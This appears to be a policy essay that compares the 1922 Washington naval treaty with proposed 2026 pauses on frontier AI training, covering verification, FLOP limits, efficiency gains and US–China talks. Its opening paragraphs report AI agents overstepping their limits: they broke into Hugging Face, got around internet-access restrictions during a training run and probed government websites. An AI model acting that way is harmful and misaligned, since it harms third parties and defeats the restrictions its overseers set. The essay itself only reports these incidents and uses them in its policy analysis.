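Several companies halted some of their own training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then stopped part of the post-training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Its rival Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

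OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during a training run. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) that the company would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, an article in the Brazilian magazine Veja, describes how incidents involving Australian and American government websites drew attention to unsupervised agents.

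These pauses are more like a navy's decision to postpone a ship than like the building holiday. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again, and its competitors remained free to continue. A binding agreement would require governments to stop every developer under their jurisdiction and would give other governments some way to check compliance. Scher and colleagues estimate that if all American companies stopped and no other country's did, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A single American company that stopped would have less time, because it also has American rivals.

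Some AI company leaders have said they would prefer to slow down together. According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the World Economic Forum in early 2026, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same.

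The American and Chinese governments began with a more modest step. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. The Chinese government confirmed both but wrote "AI" in place of "super intelligence", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the talks concern the systems the institute wants to prevent.

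Describing the agenda on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen nine days later, officials had not yet settled the details of the incident channel, Veja reported. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

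None of these commitments limits training. Scher and colleagues sketch six stages for reaching a full agreement, with communication channels in the second and negotiations on a training ban in the third. Trump has so far rejected that third stage. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI was "almost completely good" but needed careful management. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

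## What a pause on battleships shows about a pause on training

The building holiday let navies keep using their existing battleships, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let companies keep using their existing models. A navy with eighteen battleships could send them to at most eighteen places, whereas a company can run one model on as many chips as it can get. Because the draft would let factories keep making chips, the number of working copies could grow many times over during a moratorium. The Washington treaty capped the size of each fleet as well as new construction, but the draft does not limit how heavily people may use a permitted model.

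### Matching the naval rules to AI

Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 treaty as a precedent for numerical limits and for declarations. The other matches in this table are inferences from the naval record.

| Naval treaties | AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Laying a keel | Starting a training run | A hull stays on its slipway, but a developer can pause a run, move it or split it. |
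| Standard displacement | Training FLOP | Inspectors can weigh a finished ship, but a finished model does not show how much computation went into it. |
| Reconstruction | Post-training | Rebuilding a battleship took years, and post-training can take days. |
| Treaty cruisers | Runs just below the threshold | Cruisers stayed weaker than battleships, but small runs may soon match today's large ones. |
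| Treaty cruisers | Heavier inference | Inference gets more out of the existing models instead of adding weaker ones. |

The difference between tonnage and FLOP matters most for detecting violations. British constructors could check the *Gorizia*'s weight five years after it entered service, because a ship's displacement can still be measured after it is built. An inspector can tell from the size of a model's file how many parameters it has, but not how long the developer spent training them. An inspector who missed the training run would have to rely on the data centre's logs, which the owner might have altered.

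The reconstruction of old battleships is a closer match for post-training. The 1922 rules limited both the weight a navy could add to an old battleship and the purpose of the work, and navies stretched the purpose to cover new engines. A rule about the purpose of post-training would lead to similar disputes, because developers use much the same methods to train a model to refuse dangerous requests as to train it to write better programs. The AI draft mostly avoids this problem by limiting the amount of post-training.

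Its ceiling on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, is about 3 per cent of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. That limit would probably have blocked DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, compared with 3 × 10²⁴ for V3. These estimates are too rough to give an exact difference, but the extra training probably used several times the ceiling.

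While battleship building was paused, navies built cruisers up to the largest size the treaties allowed, and developers would probably train many models just under a FLOP threshold in the same way. Cruisers could not be combined into a battleship, but a developer might divide one large training run among several companies or countries so that each part stayed under the threshold. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, treats this as an accounting problem, separate from the problem of finding a secret data centre.

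Daley also points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra inference without a new training run. A company that spent more on inference during a moratorium would improve the results of the models it was allowed to keep, whereas building cruisers did not improve a navy's existing battleships. The company's training chips would be free for inference from the first day.

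### What outsiders can see

The Washington treaty did not need inspectors because its most important rule was easy to check from outside. Robert Farley, a lecturer on security at the University of Kentucky, writes in *Asia's Arms Race* (19FortyFive) that battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide".

Views differ on how far this applies to AI. Aditya Sinha writes in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that a data centre training a new model looks exactly the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Daley, however, calls a large frontier training run "a reasonably visible industrial event" because it needs chips, power and coordination.

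Both can be right, because Sinha is describing what the chips are doing and Daley is describing the installation that holds them. A satellite can find a large data centre as easily as a shipyard. But everyone at Washington already knew where the shipyards were, and the treaty depended on seeing what was in them. The equivalent for AI is knowing what work the chips are doing, and the same chips may serve paying customers and train a model within a single day.

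Daley's point also depends on the threshold. A run that uses 100,000 chips for weeks is an industrial operation, but one at the draft treaty's limit could take place in an ordinary building, so a strict limit is harder to police than a loose one. The naval limit didn't have this problem because even a smaller battleship was hundreds of feet long.

Inspectors inside the data centre could tell far more, but they would also learn things their hosts wanted to hide. Daley takes his main example from the talks on banning nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven. Earthquake sensors could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but they were also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that year left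 out underground tests, and Sinha concludes that it banned only what outsiders could detect.

On AI, Daley expects these difficulties to feed one another:

1. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see.
2. The restriction leaves doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks reveal more, and the fear of spying grows.

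Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because software that can detect a forbidden training run from power readings can also use those readings to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Daley proposes that the two sides agree beforehand on exactly what each instrument reveals, and that the inspected side be allowed to check what the inspectors keep. He says that nobody has shown this to work against a hostile government.

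The naval powers avoided this problem by never letting one another's officers into their dockyards, which allowed extensive cheating on tonnage. They could still easily check the main prohibition, on new battleships, and only the details went unchecked. A training moratorium could not accept the same tradeoff, because without inspections governments would have difficulty checking even its main prohibition.

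### How quickly building could resume

British shipyards lost capacity during the holiday because they had too little work. The data centres that train AI would not lie idle in the same way, because their owners could earn money by using them for inference. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) mentions AI capital spending of up to $9 trillion over the next five years. A moratorium would presumably reduce that sum, but as long as demand for inference kept growing, the capacity for a large training run would grow too.

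The next table compares how long it takes to build battleships, build data centres and run training jobs. The data-centre times are from Finke, and the training times are calculated from half the maximum speed of an H100 chip.

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| *Nelson*, keel to completion | almost 5 years |
| *King George V*, keel to service | almost 4 years |
| *North Carolina*, keel to service | 3½ years |
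| Data centre of about a gigawatt, fastest current plan | 12 months |
| Frontier data centre, fastest so far | about 4 months |
| Run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | about 2 months |
| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 H100s | 12 days |

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be 500 times the limit in the draft treaty, yet a company with enough chips could finish it in about a twentieth of the time the *North Carolina* took. Developers also need time to prepare data beforehand and to test and improve the model afterwards, so the whole process would take longer, but still months.

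This changes how much warning a notice period gives. Japan's rivals had seven years between its notice and the *Yamato*'s entry into service. If a party to a training moratorium gave the four months' notice that Finke recommends and then trained a model for two months, its rivals would have about six months. Daley adds that a system that detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

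A long ban on frontier training might erode AI capacity partly by sending researchers into other jobs, as the lack of orders did with warship workers. Restrictions on research would speed this up. But unlike turret fitters, who could not practise on cargo ships, researchers could keep many of their skills through small training runs that the ban permitted.

### Ships wear out and models do not

Every country in the holiday knew that its fleet was ageing and would shrink unless it started building again. The replacement tables therefore set a date for each navy to lay down each new ship.

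An AI model is a file that can be copied without loss. Its owner would replace worn-out chips with faster ones, so the same model would probably become cheaper to run each year. Models do go out of date, because they lack information about events after their training unless someone supplies it, and because attackers find ways around their safeguards. Owners could fix some of these faults with small amounts of post-training.

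Governments would therefore feel less pressure to end a moratorium than the navies felt in the 1930s. This helps if the purpose is to wait until researchers can make AI safe, however long that takes. It also means there is no natural date for resuming work, so negotiators would have to invent one or agree on a safety test.

The same durability makes a model harder to give up. When a navy scrapped a battleship, others could watch it being broken up and count the ships that remained, but a company that deletes a model cannot prove that nobody kept a copy. An AI treaty could therefore hardly repeat the part of the Washington bargain in which governments destroyed named ships in front of witnesses.

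### Progress under a fixed limit

Naval designers improved their ships slowly under the 35,000-ton limit. The *North Carolina*'s engines were 2.7 times as powerful as those of the *Nelson*, begun fifteen years earlier, an average gain of about 7 per cent a year.

Training methods have improved much faster. If the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls by a constant factor each year, the effect of a fixed limit is easy to work out:

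equivalent FLOP under today's methods = limit × (yearly factor)^years

If training efficiency triples each year, as the draft treaty estimates, developers would match the 2.7-fold gain of those fifteen years in about eleven months. This compares only the pace of improvement under a cap, since engine power and training efficiency are different things. The table also shows the result for a sixfold yearly improvement, and how far governments would have to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to offset the gains.

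| Years | Equivalent at 3 times a year | Equivalent at 6 times a year | Limit needed at 3 times | Limit needed at 6 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 times the limit | 6 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 times | 36 times | 1.1 × 10²³ | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 3 | 27 times | 216 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.6 × 10²¹ |

After three years, a training run at the limit could do what once took 27 times as much computation at the slower rate of progress, or 216 times as much at the faster rate. Even at the slower rate, developers would need only about fifteen months to match DeepSeek-R1 and about a year and a half to match gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that Scher and colleagues estimate took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

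Lowering the limit each year would keep abilities level but make the limit harder to enforce. Sixteen H100s, the most that people could keep outside monitored facilities under the draft, would now need two years to reach the limit. In three years, at the slower rate, they could complete an equivalent run in about four weeks. At the faster rate, the necessary limit would fall below 10²² FLOP, the smallest run for which the draft requires approval.

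These figures depend heavily on the assumed factor, which nobody knows well. It comes from past models, and improvements arrive unevenly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. If he is right, a factor of three may be too low. He runs a leading AI company and can see the work from inside, but his claim is not a measurement of training efficiency.

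If a ban on research held the factor to 1.5, three years would bring a gain of only 3.4 times. The gap between 3.4 and 216 is far larger than any cheating on tonnage, which reached 32 per cent in the worst naval case. The rate of progress in methods could therefore matter more to a FLOP limit than the accuracy of the declarations.

Governments would have to estimate that rate to know how far to lower the limit. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* in September 2026 that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred a slowdown to a full pause. The naval treaties are no help in controlling the research itself. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the arms treaties of the period restricted particular weapons and their use, and that none tried to stop the spread of the science behind them.

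### Whether the treaty favoured the power that left

The most direct use of the Washington treaty against AI limits comes from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before a summit between Trump and Xi, recommends talks with China and opposes any binding agreement. It gives two reasons from history:

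- A power can leave a treaty openly and build what it likes while its former partners remain constrained. The example is Japan, which it says withdrew in 1934 and "began unrestricted construction".
- A power can stay in a treaty and cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

On this account, the Washington treaty gave an advantage to whichever party was willing to defect. The remaining members had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

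The dates do not support the claim about unrestricted construction.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice. |
| 31 December 1936 | The 1922 and 1930 treaties end for all their members. |
| 1 January 1937 | Britain lays down two battleships. |
| 29 July 1937 | The weaker treaty of 1936 takes effect for the United States, Britain and France. |
| November 1937 | Japan lays down the *Yamato*. |
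| 30 June 1938 | The three governments raise their limit to 45,000 tons. |

Every limit stayed in force for two years after Japan gave notice, then lapsed for all five powers on the same day. Britain began building new battleships ten months before Japan did. Finke also misdates the exit, saying that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. The treaty lasted less than fifteen years, and Japan gave notice two years before it ended.

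R Street's argument is stronger for the eleven months after July 1937, when a treaty limited American, British and French battleships to 35,000 tons each and Japan had no limit. But the three countries had accepted these limits after Japan walked out of the conference, and they had included clauses that let them respond to countries outside the treaty. Britain had already laid down all five of its *King George V* class, so the limits legally bound two American battleships at most.

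The argument about planning is stronger. Britain had to order guns for its new battleships before it knew what calibre Japan would accept, while Japan had been designing the *Yamato* since 1934. A power that expects to leave a treaty can prepare for its end, while partners who hope to save the treaty are reluctant to.

Even so, using its right to leave brought Japan little lasting advantage, because it also freed a much richer rival to build. From 1937 to 1941 Japan laid down four capital ships, while the United States and Britain laid down eighteen.

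A critic could still say that the treaty helped Japan before Japan withdrew. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships under the final agreement, more than Hughes's opening offer had asked Japan to surrender. That was a real loss only if Congress would have paid for the ships. Farley calls the treaties' legacy contested, weighing the money they saved against the complaint that they let Japan "break out". *Naval Arms Control Wins* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991) is more favourable and presents the treaties as an example of mutual benefit.

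The best reply to R Street is therefore that a treaty can free every member from its limits when one leaves. The Washington treaty did this by letting one power's notice end it for all. The reply is weaker for AI. Japan's rivals had years to answer the *Yamato*, but a country that had secretly prepared data and methods could finish a large training run before the others had organised theirs. An AI treaty would need to let every member prepare equally, or require a departing member to give up its chips first, as the institute's draft does.

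R Street's second warning, about secret cheating, applies to AI more directly than the Japanese case does. Daley notes that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing international system for checking compliance. Its failure is therefore good evidence against an unverified AI treaty, but weaker evidence against one with inspectors in every declared data centre.

R Street also says that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage, because counting a model's parameters does not reveal its ability. This objection does not apply to the main proposals, which would count the FLOP used in training. But FLOP is a worse measure than tonnage, because nobody can determine it by examining the finished model, and the same count corresponds to a different level of ability each year.

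R Street fears that American restraint would let China catch up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also argues that slowing American companies would slow China, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This effect has no naval counterpart, because developers can train a new model on an existing model's answers, while a Japanese yard had no similar way to build a battleship from an American one. How much a US slowdown would slow China depends on how far Chinese companies rely on American models, and a country with its own strong researchers might need those models less each year.

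### Why most writers choose nuclear precedents

Few writers on AI limits in 2026 started from the battleship treaties. Ferguson argues for AI arms control by analogy with the détente that followed the nuclear dangers of the 1950s and 1960s. Finke's survey includes the Washington treaty but calls START, the 1991 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, perhaps the closest case to an AI limit. Sinha reports that Amodei proposed SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missiles, as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. Sinha objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure a rate of improvement.

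Nuclear treaties are attractive precedents because several of them included inspections. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. The naval treaties had no inspections, so they offer little evidence about how a verified agreement works. They are more useful for studying how to divide limits among several powers and how to restart construction afterwards, problems that mostly did not arise in the treaties between the two nuclear superpowers.

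In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI limits by citing German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements. They also reject the "count-and-cap" logic of arms control because they see AI as a general-purpose technology. They note that an AI model largely wrote the section containing that phrase. Versailles is a poor guide to a voluntary agreement because the victors imposed it on Germany. The Washington powers, by contrast, chose their limits, and Japan followed the legal procedure for withdrawing.

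The objection about general-purpose technology is harder to answer. A battleship had one use, and a government that gave one up saved money it badly needed. AI companies expect to make money from their next models, and Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up useful AI abilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Debt gave governments a motive to stop building in 1921, and fear of what AI might do would have to provide most of that motive for a pause on training.

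That fear has not yet produced support for a halt, even among those who want to slow down. Amodei's September essay says that pacing "does not mean halting model training". It cites banking, where regulators sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, as a precedent for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself.

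Other writers doubt that the political conditions of 1922 exist today. A War on the Rocks article marking the centenary of the Washington treaty's ratification calls the treaty a hopeful example for managing rivalry among three powers, but says that Chinese and Russian leaders believe they can achieve security by building up arms. Farley adds that the treaty left Japan dominant in its own waters, and that the United States shows little interest in conceding the same to China.

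Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. That position closely resembles Japan's resentment of the 60 per cent ratio, although the comparison is an inference. A single FLOP limit on new training runs would formally treat every country alike, but existing models would stay in use, and Finke puts American ones about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The limit would then let China narrow the gap while the Americans could not train anything larger.

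The Americans refused Japan's common upper limit partly for the same reason. Dodge and Hochberg make nearly the same complaint about AI, saying that China would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

Goldstein and Salib think the United States should be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. Hughes had similar leverage from the fifteen unfinished American ships. He used it to propose a deal in which his own country gave up the most tonnage, whereas a threat to restrict trade would involve no such sacrifice.
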